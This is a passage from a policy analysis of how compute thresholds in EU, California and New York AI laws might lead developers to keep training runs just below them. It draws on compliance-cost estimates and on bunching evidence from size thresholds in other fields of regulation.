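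Falling training costs widen the affected range even if the law stays the same. If the cost of a 10^26 run falls from $100 million to $50 million while compliance still costs $10 million, the top of the range rises from 1.48 to about 1.7 times the threshold. At the rate of improvement that Heim and Koessler cite, the cost of a run would halve in about two years.

The formula should use the cost of the final training run rather than the developer's total budget, because shortening the run by a tenth saves a tenth of that cost and leaves most of the budget unchanged. Cottier and colleagues found that pay for research staff, including equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four large models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

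### Estimates of compliance cost

The most detailed estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which covers the European Parliament's draft rules of June 2023, not the Act that the EU later adopted. It counts only work that the law would add to existing practice. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the items are:

- €644,000 for internal evaluations, which assumes five extra staff working for about five months at San Francisco salaries
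- €410,000 for external evaluations
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system

The total compliance cost is about €1.4 million for a model at 10^26 and €1 million for one at 10^25. The Future Society calls these costs negligible, at 0.07% and 0.42% of the total investment in a model. That investment includes buying the chips outright, which makes the shares look very small. The compliance cost is about 1.4% of the cost of renting enough chips for one run at 10^26, and about 10% at 10^25. The organisation was also arguing for stricter rules, and it describes its method as "back-of-the-envelope".

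Estimates for American rules mostly count hours of paperwork. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examines the quarterly reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under the 2023 executive order. The department expected compliance to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. Three industry groups told the department this was far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year work for one company, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, though he calls all such estimates "heroic".

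AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* uses the same method to estimate that the RAISE Act would require 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. Those hours would cost between $110,000 and $280,000 at $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California impact assessment that Rinehart discusses. The estimate is weak evidence because chatbots have no access to companies' compliance records. It also leaves out fees for outside testers.

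Official documents give little indication of what a developer would spend to comply. State fiscal analyses count only what a law will cost the state. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 estimated that the Department of Justice would need low millions of dollars a year, and Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports that the department has since asked for $4.3 million. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose models says only that managing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. The same article cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that is for high-risk AI systems, which are subject to different rules.

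The next table puts these estimates into the formula, treating a euro as a dollar.

| Threshold | Cost of a run at the threshold | Compliance cost | Largest planned run that would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $98 million | $0.28 million (New York, upper estimate) | 1.08 × 10^26 |
| 10^26 | $98 million | $1.4 million (EU draft) | 1.17 × 10^26 |
| 10^26 | $225 million | $1.4 million (EU draft) | 1.11 × 10^26 |
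| 10^25 | $9.8 million | $1 million (EU draft) | 1.48 × 10^25 |
| 10^25 | $22.5 million | $1 million (EU draft) | 1.31 × 10^25 |

On these figures, the state laws would affect only developers whose plans exceed the threshold by less than about a fifth, and the EU's would affect those exceeding it by up to about half. Because the affected range grows slowly with F, large errors in the compliance estimates have a limited effect on it. If the true cost at 10^26 were $5.6 million, four times the highest estimate in the table, the range at $98 million a run would reach only about 1.35 × 10^26.

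A fast-growing developer would not stay in such a range for long. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer's planned run would grow from 10^26 to 1.17 × 10^26 in about five weeks, and to 1.48 × 10^26 in about three months. Since companies don't start a new large run every few weeks, many would go from well below the threshold to well above it. The incentive to stay below the threshold matters more for a developer that grows slowly or whose budget ends near it. Other fields of law have better data on whether firms bunch just below a threshold.

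### What belongs in the compliance cost

Many of the largest developers already do much of what the laws require. In its letter to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. Anthropic supported the bill and had a reason to present compliance as cheap. But if a company would publish a safety framework anyway, only the extra legal review, reporting and risk of fines belong in F.

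These companies are also the least likely to plan a run just above 10^26. A developer approaching the threshold for the first time is more likely to lack a framework, so its compliance cost is probably higher. Compliance could also become more expensive for everyone if companies cut back their voluntary safety work, because they would then have to do more new work to meet the same legal duties. Anthropic argued in the same letter that, without a law, competition could push companies to make such cuts.

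A developer that passes 10^26 operations can take on duties in several states, but adding up a separate estimate for each state would overstate the burden because the duties overlap. Morrison Foerster advises companies to check whether their existing frameworks can meet New York's requirements, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that rules for frontier models are converging on published safety frameworks. A company that offers its models in the EU will also have prepared for the systemic-risk duties that begin there at 10^25, long before it reaches the American threshold.

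A company's first crossing of the threshold matters most because SB 53 requires one framework covering all of a large developer's frontier models. The company sets it up once, then adds a report and risk summaries for each new release. The law defines a frontier developer as any company that "has trained" a frontier model, so a company remains one even if its next model is smaller. If $8 million of an illustrative $10 million compliance cost goes on setting up company-wide procedures and $2 million on each model, the affected range reaches 1.48 × 10^26 on the first crossing. It reaches only about 1.21 × 10^26 on the second, because stopping short would then save just the $2 million.

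Timing also affects the first decision. A company that expects to pass 10^26 next year would only postpone the $8 million set-up cost by staying below the threshold this year. At an interest rate of 10%, a year's delay is worth $0.8 million, and avoiding the $2 million cost for this year's model brings the total saving to $2.8 million. That would be enough to justify scaling back planned training runs of up to about 1.25 × 10^26. A company that plans to stay below the threshold permanently would save the set-up cost and every later year's costs, so the first-year estimates in the table understate its incentive.

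Delaying a release could cost far more than the paperwork. The Future Society's estimate for a 10^26 model includes about five months of extra internal evaluation. If staff do this while training continues, it costs €644,000 in salaries. If the evaluation delays the release of a model that would earn $500 million a year, and the company never recovers the lost sales, it costs another $220 million. If a run costs $98 million, that loss would extend the affected range to about 3.8 × 10^26. This case is extreme because SB 53 lets a developer design its own assessments and publish its report on the day of release, so most companies should be able to avoid a long wait.

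Liability is counted here as the increase in expected fines, which are the probability of a fine multiplied by its size. A 10% chance of California's maximum for one violation adds $100,000. New York's law adds somewhat more because its fines rise for repeat violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also notes that the New York law's deadline for incident reports depends on a "reasonable belief" standard, which companies could misjudge. In the EU, Company A's maximum fine would be $60 million, so a 5% chance of it is an expected fine of $3 million. Adding this to the $1 million compliance estimate would extend the EU's affected range from about 1.5 to 2 times the threshold. However, only the additional risk counts, because a provider below 10^25 can already be fined for breaching its lighter duties.

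SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have based fines on the cost of the compute used for training. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the maximum would have been 10% of that cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a $100 million run, the maximum fine for a first offence would have been $10 million, ten times California's current limit.

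Companies' complaints often concern these legal risks more than the cost of preparing documents. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice because of "legal uncertainties" and measures that it believed went beyond the Act. Three trade groups told California's legislature that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive, and that quarterly summaries of risks from internal use could expose trade secrets if the state failed to protect them. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter article published before the bill passed, predicts that employees facing dismissal could use the bill's whistleblower protections to block their dismissal in court. It also calls compliance programmes on this scale expensive. None of these objections includes a number that could go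 into the formula, but they are a good reason to treat the estimates of about a million dollars as a lower bound for some companies.

Regulators' fees may be easier to measure. The *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) on a proposed California ballot measure estimates that a new commission for frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees, annual assessments and penalties. If five companies shared $30 million equally, each would pay $6 million a year, several times The Future Society's entire estimate. The report says companies could change their research or investment decisions in response, but that this is uncertain.

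In the EU, a provider that passes the threshold can still try to avoid the cost by contesting the presumption of systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the provider keeps the full duties, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. A provider that expects a one-in-four chance of success should reduce its estimate of F by about a quarter and add the cost of making the case. The lower estimate makes stopping short of the threshold slightly less attractive.

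### When a smaller run costs more

The formula assumes that a developer has chosen the size it wants at the market price of compute. Many developers would train a larger model if they had more chips, time or money. For them, the last operations in the run are worth much more than they cost. Take a developer that would like to use 2 × 10^26 operations but has only enough chips for 1.05 × 10^26. If it cut the run to 10^26, it would lose $9.8 million in value and save $5 million in computing, a net loss of about $4.8 million. A developer that freely chose 1.05 × 10^26 would lose $0.12 million by making the same cut. With a compliance cost of $1.4 million, only the developer that chose freely would stop at the threshold.

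The assumption about value also affects whether the model predicts that a threshold encourages efficiency. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter article, argues that developers already want to reduce compute costs and that a threshold gives them another reason to do so. The notch model supports this only in part. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount, an algorithm that makes every operation twice as useful adds the same value whether or not the developer stops at the threshold, so the cliff doesn't increase the reward for inventing it. The argument works better for a developer that needs a fixed level of capability. If reaching that level takes 1.3 × 10^26 operations today, a method that saves a quarter of them reduces the run to 9.75 × 10^25 and also removes the compliance cost.

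Competition to have the leading model is probably the strongest reason for a developer not to stop at the threshold. A developer planning 1.2 × 10^26 operations would ordinarily lose $1.9 million by stopping there, so it would do so to avoid a $10 million compliance cost. But if having the leading model is worth an extra $500 million, and the smaller run lowers the developer's chance of leading from 50% to 45%, the expected loss from stopping rises by $25 million, and the developer does better to train the larger model and comply. This added loss doesn't apply to a company that has no prospect of leading, or that sells a cheaper product to customers who don't need the best model.

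The leading companies' runs are already too large, which gives them another reason to ignore the cliff. At Epoch's price, a developer planning a run the size of Grok 4's would lose about $400 million by stopping at 10^26, even if there were no prize for first place.

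## Using evidence from size thresholds in other laws

The notch formula assumes that a developer trains a smaller model whenever that costs less than complying. Labour, securities, banking and vehicle laws have had fixed thresholds for years, so economists have been able to study how firms behave near them. Firms often cluster just below a threshold. Some have limited their growth, but others have only reported a smaller number or changed who owns their shares.

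### How a bunching estimate works

To measure bunching, an economist has to estimate how many firms there would be at each size if the threshold did not exist. One method is to leave out the sizes near the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the rest, and extend the curve across the gap. Suppose the curve gives 400 firms with 46 to 49 employees and the actual count is 520, an excess of 120. If those firms would otherwise have been larger, about 120 should be missing just above 49. The affected range ends at the size where the counts return to the curve.

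The best-known application is to France, where firms with at least 50 employees must set up a works council of elected staff representatives, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007, mainly for about 200,000 manufacturing firms. In most countries firm sizes follow a power law, meaning the number of firms falls by a roughly constant percentage for each 1% increase in size. The power law they fitted for France predicts about 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. The tax records instead show a peak at 49 employees, then a sharp drop, with fewer firms than predicted up to about 59 employees.

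Above 59 employees, the number of firms falls with size at the normal rate again, but it stays lower than the counts of smaller firms would predict. A fixed cost alone would produce a peak just below the threshold and a gap just above it, but no shortage of much larger firms. Garicano and colleagues therefore concluded that the rules mostly raise the cost of each worker, by an estimated 2.3%. Their fit also subtracts a fixed amount, so the total cost jumps at 50 employees by only about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, roughly €6,700. The French rules are thus a small notch followed by a kink. The AI laws are closer to a pure notch, because a safety framework costs about as much for a run of 10^27 operations as for one of 2 × 10^26. If developers respond to these laws, there should be a peak and a gap around the threshold but no shortage of much larger models.

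Researchers can also estimate the missing distribution from the years before the rule. The New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), did this for the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened bank regulation after the financial crisis and set one of its thresholds at $10 billion in assets. Among banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets, the share of quarterly observations below $10 billion rose from 48% in the five years before the Act to 77% in the five years after it, according to the trade publication MReport. The researchers found no similar shift between $7 billion and $9 billion, so a general change in bank sizes is an unlikely explanation.

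### Firms that stay smaller

Banks had good reasons to stay below $10 billion. Above it, the fees they earn from debit cards are capped. After four quarters in a row above it, they must also run annual stress tests, which forecast their losses and capital in a bad economy, and publish the results. But banks may stay below the threshold only temporarily. An adviser to banks told MReport that he thought they were delaying the crossing while they prepared for the expense. Banks near the threshold have also tended to slow their growth by taking in fewer deposits, and then to cross it quickly by buying other banks.

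If a threshold causes firms to bunch just below it, the bunching should fade when regulators remove the threshold. Dodd-Frank originally applied its rules for large banks all at once at $50 billion. In 2019 regulators replaced that step with four categories, each adding a smaller set of duties. Siedlarek and Wang, in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, found less bunching just below $50 billion after the change. This supports the view that the rule had caused the earlier bunching, though the result rests on a small number of firms because few American banks are that large.

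The French tax records also seem to show firms limiting their growth to stay below 50 employees. About 12% of firms with 49 employees reported the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. In an average year, about 550 firms grew from 49 or fewer employees to 50 or more, while about 700 crossed the equivalent line at 48. Garicano and colleagues found that firms just below 50 employees also got more from their existing staff. Annual hours per worker at these firms were about 3.6% higher than the trend predicted, and investment per worker also rose.

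Japan's fuel-economy rules set a target for each weight class, and heavier cars face easier targets. Suppose the target drops by one kilometre per litre at 1,200 kg. A carmaker with a 1,190 kg model can meet the rule by improving the engine or by adding 10 kg. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that carmakers made cars heavier in response. In an earlier draft, they estimated that 10% of vehicles were bunched at the weight thresholds, and that the resulting harm was $1,500 for each car whose weight had changed, or about $700 million a year. That estimate depends on the value they assign to the harm that heavier cars do to others, for example in crashes. The bunching is harder to dispute, because buyers and regulators can check a car's weight.

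The Japanese case closely parallels a compute threshold. The government was not trying to control weight itself, just as training compute is only a proxy for a model's risk. In both cases, the firm can change the measured feature at the design stage while barely changing what the law is meant to control. However, an extra 10 kg makes a car slightly worse for everyone else, while stopping a training run 5% early does no harm in itself. The public loses out because a nearly identical model escapes the duties.

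A developer that trains with 0.95 × 10^26 operations instead of 1.05 × 10^26 to stay under a 10^26 threshold is making the same kind of change as a bank that turns away deposits. The developer can also make up for the smaller run with other inputs, as French firms did with longer working hours.

### Firms that report a smaller number

Later research suggests that the peak at 49 employees in France comes from how firms report their size. The peak appears in tax records, where each firm declares its own number of employees. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recalculated that number for 2002 to 2015 from social security records, which list every employee's job and pay. The peak disappears in the recalculated figures, even though they use the tax form's definition of firm size, the average of the headcounts at the end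 of each quarter.

Many firms declare an inaccurate headcount even when they have nothing to gain. At most sizes, about half declared fewer employees than the social security records showed. Near the threshold the share rose to about 70%, and the errors had a suspicious pattern. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to declare exactly one too few, firms with 51 exactly two too few, and so on, which put them all at 49. Some firms declared 49 even when they were more than 20 employees over the threshold. Errors in the rebuilt figures could blur a real peak at 49, but they would do so in both directions. Some firms declaring 49 would then appear to have 48, and the records showed no such pattern.

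Garicano and colleagues thought misreporting was unlikely to matter much, because employers who lied to the tax or social security authorities risked large fines and prison. But Askenazy and colleagues point out that the headcount on the tax form generally doesn't affect the tax bill, so the tax authority has little reason to check it. Labour inspectors look for individual workers whom an employer has failed to declare, and seldom verify the total.

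Under-reporting also helped firms avoid having a works council. Whether a firm legally needs one depends on its full-time-equivalent count, which is more complicated than the headcount it declares. In practice, the share of single-site firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but did not jump when the full-time-equivalent count did, probably because unions and employees could see only the declared figure. The full-time-equivalent count was hard to establish even in court. In June 2017, France's supreme civil court settled whether a company had reached 50 employees in late 2004 and early 2005. For one of the disputed months, the works council's auditor had counted 50.31 employees and the company's auditor 49.98.

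It is still unclear how much of the French response was real. Firms that declared 49 employees later grew about as much in reconstructed size as firms that declared 50 or more. Ten years later, firms that had under-reported were almost as likely as the others to declare more than 50. But Askenazy and colleagues also found slight signs that actual headcounts just below the threshold changed less from year to year. They warn that under-reporting firms had been growing faster beforehand, so comparing them with other firms cannot establish cause and effect. Garicano and colleagues had repeated their estimate with official headcounts from social security data and found similar costs. Their result depends mainly on the shortage of firms at all sizes above 50, and much less on the peak. The later work therefore attributes most of the peak to under-reporting, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect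 on growth.

AI developers also calculate the number that decides their duties. A developer near 10^26 operations could leave out those used for abandoned runs or synthetic data, or assume that its chips ran less efficiently than they did. The EU guidelines accept an error of 30%, so a provider that used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP could report 0.91 × 10^25. In France, small distortions of a number that nobody checked were common, though Transformer's point that companies are unlikely to lie about a model's size may hold for large lies. A cloud provider's records could reveal misreporting, as social security records did in France, but only if a regulator can see them and knows which operations to count.

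### Firms that change their form or ownership

Some thresholds depend on a figure that a company can lower without shrinking its business. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed US companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies whose public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008) asked whether companies near that threshold tried to stay below it.

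Gao and colleagues found that some companies did try to stay below the $75 million threshold. These companies invested less, which is a real change in size. They also paid more cash to shareholders, which lowers the value of what remains in the company, and disclosed more bad news, which can hold down the share price. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. A company that buys back outsiders' shares can fall below $75 million with the same products, staff and customers. This evidence is hard to interpret, mainly because share prices move for many reasons and a company may cut investment or buy back shares without considering the threshold. Bunching below $75 million was also modest, and it almost disappeared after 2010.

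Companies can also split to stay under a threshold. A French firm that wants to grow to 50 employees could become two firms of 25 under one owner, although it would have to file separate accounts and show that each firm operated independently. Garicano and colleagues checked for this by separating independent firms from members of larger groups. The drop at 50 employees also appeared among independent firms, so splitting cannot explain the whole drop. It shrank when they combined each group's subsidiaries, which suggests that some groups had reorganized. But they found no surge of new firms with 45 to 49 employees, as there would have been if many groups were setting up subsidiaries just under the limit.

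Thresholds can encourage banks to merge. A bank that is going to cross $10 billion anyway has a reason to cross by a wide margin, because that spreads the new costs over more business. ICLE, a law and economics think tank critical of the Dodd-Frank thresholds, argues that they have sped up consolidation. Banks also merge to save costs and enter new markets, so a merger near a threshold is weak evidence by itself that the threshold caused it.

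In AI law, this response is more useful for avoiding a revenue threshold than a compute threshold, because the number of operations used to train a model stays the same whoever owns it. Splitting a developer into subsidiaries doesn't reduce the revenue counted under the state laws, which includes affiliates' revenue. But a parent company can reduce it by giving up control of a laboratory, much as a listed company could lower its public float by changing who held its shares.

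### What bunching says about cost

If firms give up profit to stay below a threshold, the amount they give up shows how much they think the duties would cost. This is useful because companies have a reason to exaggerate the cost in their own estimates. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) estimated the cost of the Dodd-Frank rules from the sizes of banks near the thresholds, and found it substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. The data covered 19 years of bank reports and the thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion, according to Columbia Business School, where Xiao teaches. Bank assets are a better measure for this purpose than the French headcount, since regulators examine banks' accounts closely.

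Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, did the same for listed companies. For three thresholds in US disclosure and governance rules, they compared the distribution of company sizes with the distribution before each rule began. In a 2022 draft, Ewens and colleagues estimated the total compliance cost at 4.1% of the median company's market value, but they concluded that these costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies. A rule can therefore cause visible bunching at its threshold while having little effect on the industry as a whole.

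These estimates depend on an assumption about how hard it is to stay below the threshold. Many firms will avoid even a rule that costs them little if avoiding it is easy, but few will if it is hard, and the rule may then look harmless. Garicano and colleagues had to assume how quickly the benefit of extra workers falls as a firm grows, much as the notch formula assumes that each doubling of compute is worth the same amount. Their estimate of 2.3% falls to 0.7% under one assumption and rises to 5.9% under another. They also count every firm that declares 49 employees as having 49. A firm that has 55 employees and declares 49 has given up no growth, so its position is weak evidence of what the rules would cost it.

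Costs to a firm's owners can also differ from costs to society. Askenazy and colleagues found that annual profit was about €6,400 per employee in firms that declared 40 to 49 employees and €5,300 in firms that declared 50 or more. For a firm of 50 people, the difference is about €55,000. Works councils and profit-sharing could account for about €40,000 of it, but profit-sharing only moves money from owners to staff. Garicano and colleagues estimated a much larger cost for the whole economy, 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. They acknowledge that this leaves out any wider benefits of the rules, such as fewer accidents. Similarly, if an AI developer stopped at 10^26 operations, its decision would be evidence of what the duties cost the developer, but not of how much harm they might prevent.

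### Why AI developers are harder to study

French researchers could count thousands of firms on each side of the threshold, and those firms reported their size every year. Very few developers train models near 10^26 operations, and a developer may finish only one such run in a year. If six models fell close to the threshold and each were equally likely to land on either side, five or more would fall below it about one time in nine by chance alone.

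Researchers also cannot repeat the before-and-after comparison they made for banks, because the threshold of 10^26 operations is older than the models that reach it, which leaves no earlier distribution to compare with. Fitting a curve to smaller and larger models is not much better, because the typical size of a large training run changes so much from year to year. For example, a developer that goes from 5 × 10^25 operations to 2.5 × 10^26 leaves a gap just above the threshold even if the law played no part in its decision.

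Fast growth also weakens the incentive to stay below a threshold. In France, the affected range ran from 49 employees to about 59. A firm growing by 5% a year would need almost four years to pass through it, and could save money in each of those years by staying at 49. A developer whose planned compute grows fivefold a year would pass through a range of the same proportional width in about six weeks. The evidence from France and from American banks therefore applies best to a developer whose compute budget has levelled off near 10^26 operations, because it would face the same choice with each new model.

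## Checking what a training-compute threshold leaves out

A developer that stops just short of 10^26 operations can spend the money it saves on things that don't count toward the threshold. It can have the finished model use more compute on each answer, improve its data and algorithms, build on an existing model, or train several smaller models. Developers already do all of this to cut costs or improve their products, so a cliff only adds to their existing incentives. But if these changes make up for the smaller training run, the public gets a model of much the same capability, and its developer avoids the duties that come with crossing the threshold.

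The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) settle most questions about what counts as training compute under EU law, while the California and New York definitions leave more of them open.

| Where the effort goes | EU count | California and New York count |
|---|---|---|
| More computation per answer after release | No | Not listed |
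| Experiments that lead to better training methods | No | Not listed |
| Generating private training data | Yes, including data later discarded | Unclear |
| Fine-tuning by the original developer | Yes | Yes |
| Merging the weights of existing models | Yes, for all the models merged | Unclear |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | No | Not listed |
| Separate smaller models | Each model on its own | Each model on its own |

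### More computation per answer

A trained model often gives a better answer if it does more work first, such as writing out a long chain of reasoning or producing many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses illustrative figures, not measurements, to suggest that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that does enough extra work per answer.

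*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a rough way to combine training and inference compute, by taking a weighted sum of their logarithms. If the weights are equal, a developer that cuts training from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 0.95 × 10^26 can recover the lost capability with about 10.5% more computation per answer. The weights probably differ from task to task, since long reasoning helps more with a mathematical proof than with recalling an obscure fact.

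The cost of this exchange depends on how heavily people use the model. The same paper cites a report that inference uses about four times as much compute as training. At that ratio, the model in the example would use 4.2 × 10^26 operations answering questions over its life. The smaller training run saves 10^25 operations, but 10.5% more work on every answer adds 4.4 × 10^25. At Epoch AI's price for Grok 4, and if an operation costs the same in training and inference, the developer ends up about $34 million worse off, which is far more than any estimate of the cost of complying with the American laws.

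The developer can avoid most of this expense by using the extra inference only on difficult questions. If those are 1% of the total, the extra inference costs about $0.4 million, while the savings on training are almost $10 million. Anyone who wants a model's help with a weapon needs only a handful of difficult answers, so the inference costs that limit a commercial service would hardly deter them.

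Neither the EU nor the states count the computation a model uses to reason after deployment. The AI Act's recitals limit the count to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the Act's phrase about computation used for training can cover later reasoning unless a regulator interprets it very broadly. The laws better cover the training that teaches a model to reason, which developers mostly do through reinforcement learning. California and New York list reinforcement learning by name, and the EU counts it too.

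*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, would probably have escaped California's SB 1047, even though legislators meant the bill to cover the next generation of frontier models. OpenAI wanted better answers and is unlikely to have been trying to avoid regulation, since it released the models before any developer had duties under the EU or state thresholds.

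Counting inference would also cause problems. A developer can't know before training how much computation users will ask for, and a total over the model's life would mostly measure its popularity. Computation per answer is a more relevant measure, but the developer or the user can change it at any time after release.

### Better data and algorithms

Improved methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* gives several examples, including Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text. It also mentions mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of the model's parameters, using fewer operations per token.

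Critics of thresholds often cite shrinking model sizes as evidence of this progress. Hyperdimensional's 2024 article points out that models with 8 billion parameters had matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months. But parameter count is a poor guide to training compute, because developers often train small models on far more data. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train, while one with 3.8 billion took only 7.5 × 10^22.

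The guidelines exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as research into more efficient training. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 operations on experiments and finds a method that cuts its final run from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25. It has used 1.4 × 10^26 operations in all, more than it first planned, yet its counted total is now below 10^26. The developer would have good reason to do this without any law, since it can reuse the method on every later model. Final runs are already a small part of research compute at companies like OpenAI, as Denain and Wu found, so most of that compute already goes to work that a threshold counts little or not at all.

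The EU's compute count includes some of the work of improving training data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are public. A provider that replaces a longer training run with a large amount of carefully selected synthetic data may therefore not lower its count. It can still lower the count by cleaning or selecting human-written text, which takes relatively little compute.

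### Building on an existing model

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour substantially with very little compute. The laws count that compute when the original developer does the fine-tuning, but another company's fine-tuning usually uses too little to reach the state threshold or meet the Commission's one-third test.

Merging models takes even less compute. According to Hyperdimensional, the Japanese company Sakana AI merged open-source models, with no training from scratch, into one that outperformed each of them on benchmarks. The Commission's rule is to add up the training compute of the component models. If a provider averages the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, so the merged model crosses the EU threshold. The position is less clear for a company that merges two models made by others. Merging uses almost no compute, so the company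 would not meet the one-third test. In California and New York, a regulator would have to argue that merging is a "material modification".

Distillation is a harder case because the smaller model learns from the larger one's answers and may share no weights with it. The smaller model keeps much of the larger one's ability and costs less to run, so developers distil models even when they have no legal reason to.

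New York tried to cover these models in its original RAISE Act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and to models distilled from them. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that the distillation itself had to cost more than $5 million in compute. At Epoch AI's compute price for Grok 4, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold.

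Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but wrote that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. She was objecting to the bill as a whole. The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the Act's definition of a frontier model with California's, which doesn't mention distillation, and so removed the rule on distilled models. The rule never applied to anyone, because the Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

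The original rule was also limited because the Act placed duties only on large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A startup that had spent $20 million distilling another company's model, and had trained no other frontier models, would have owed no duties. The rule mattered most for companies that had already trained a frontier model. For example, a company that had spent $150 million on a large model and $20 million distilling a smaller one would have owed duties for both.

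Under the amended Act, the company has to publish transparency reports only for the large model, not for the smaller one distilled from it. It must still maintain its safety framework if its revenue exceeds $500 million. If it keeps the large model for internal use and sells only the distilled one, its customers may never see a report on the product they use. The state would still receive the company's summaries of risks from internal use.

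The EU's treatment of distillation depends on who does it. The guidelines let a provider leave out the compute used to train the larger model, but the provider must count the compute used to generate private data with it. Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, a tenth of which come from a model with a trillion parameters. Training takes about 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the synthetic data add another 2 × 10^24. The total of 6.2 × 10^24 is below the EU threshold, even if training the larger model took 10^26. If the company had generated ten times as much data and discarded nine-tenths of it, the total would be about 2.4 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

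If a provider distils its own systemic-risk model, the smaller version may carry the same duties as the original. The guidelines treat everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, and they name distillation as a technique that makes separate models hard to tell apart. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), from the law firm DLA Piper, also interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute towards its smaller variants. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for the larger model's training compute, and a provider could argue that a model trained from scratch on another model's answers is a new model. A competitor that distils the same model clearly benefits from the exclusion.

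### Several smaller models

All these laws count operations model by model. A developer that trains three models, each with 4 × 10^25 operations, has used 1.2 × 10^26 in total but has no frontier model under the state laws. Each of the three is well above the EU threshold.

Three models that share 1.2 × 10^26 training operations are not equivalent to one model trained with all of them, because how well a model predicts depends on its own training. A specialised model might match the larger one within its field, and if it is specialised enough, it falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model. But splitting a run wastes compute if the developer wants general ability, because each model has to learn the same language and basic facts. Splitting is probably the least commercially appealing way to stay under a threshold, even though many companies sell models in several sizes.

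Splitting up a model or its training run does not change how much compute counts toward the threshold. A mixture-of-experts model is one model, so all of its training compute goes into one total. The same applies to a run spread across several data centres, as many large developers want to do because of electricity supply. Hyperdimensional raises the concern that a government would find such runs harder to detect, which would make the law harder to enforce but would not change the developer's legal duties.

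A training-compute threshold can miss capability added after training, when developers connect a model to software tools, memory and other models. The resulting system can do things that none of its parts could do alone. Ansari argues that capability lies as much in this surrounding software as in the model. Caputo notes that the AI Act's provisions cover general-purpose "models", a word that made sense when legislators chose it but now fits systems and agents poorly. Two companies could offer equally capable agents, one built on a single model above the threshold and the other on several models below it, but only the first would have duties tied to a frontier model.

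### Falling compute needs

A fixed threshold matches the capability legislators had in mind less and less closely over time, even if no developer changes its plans because of the law. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / r^t after t years. If r is 3, it will take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two.

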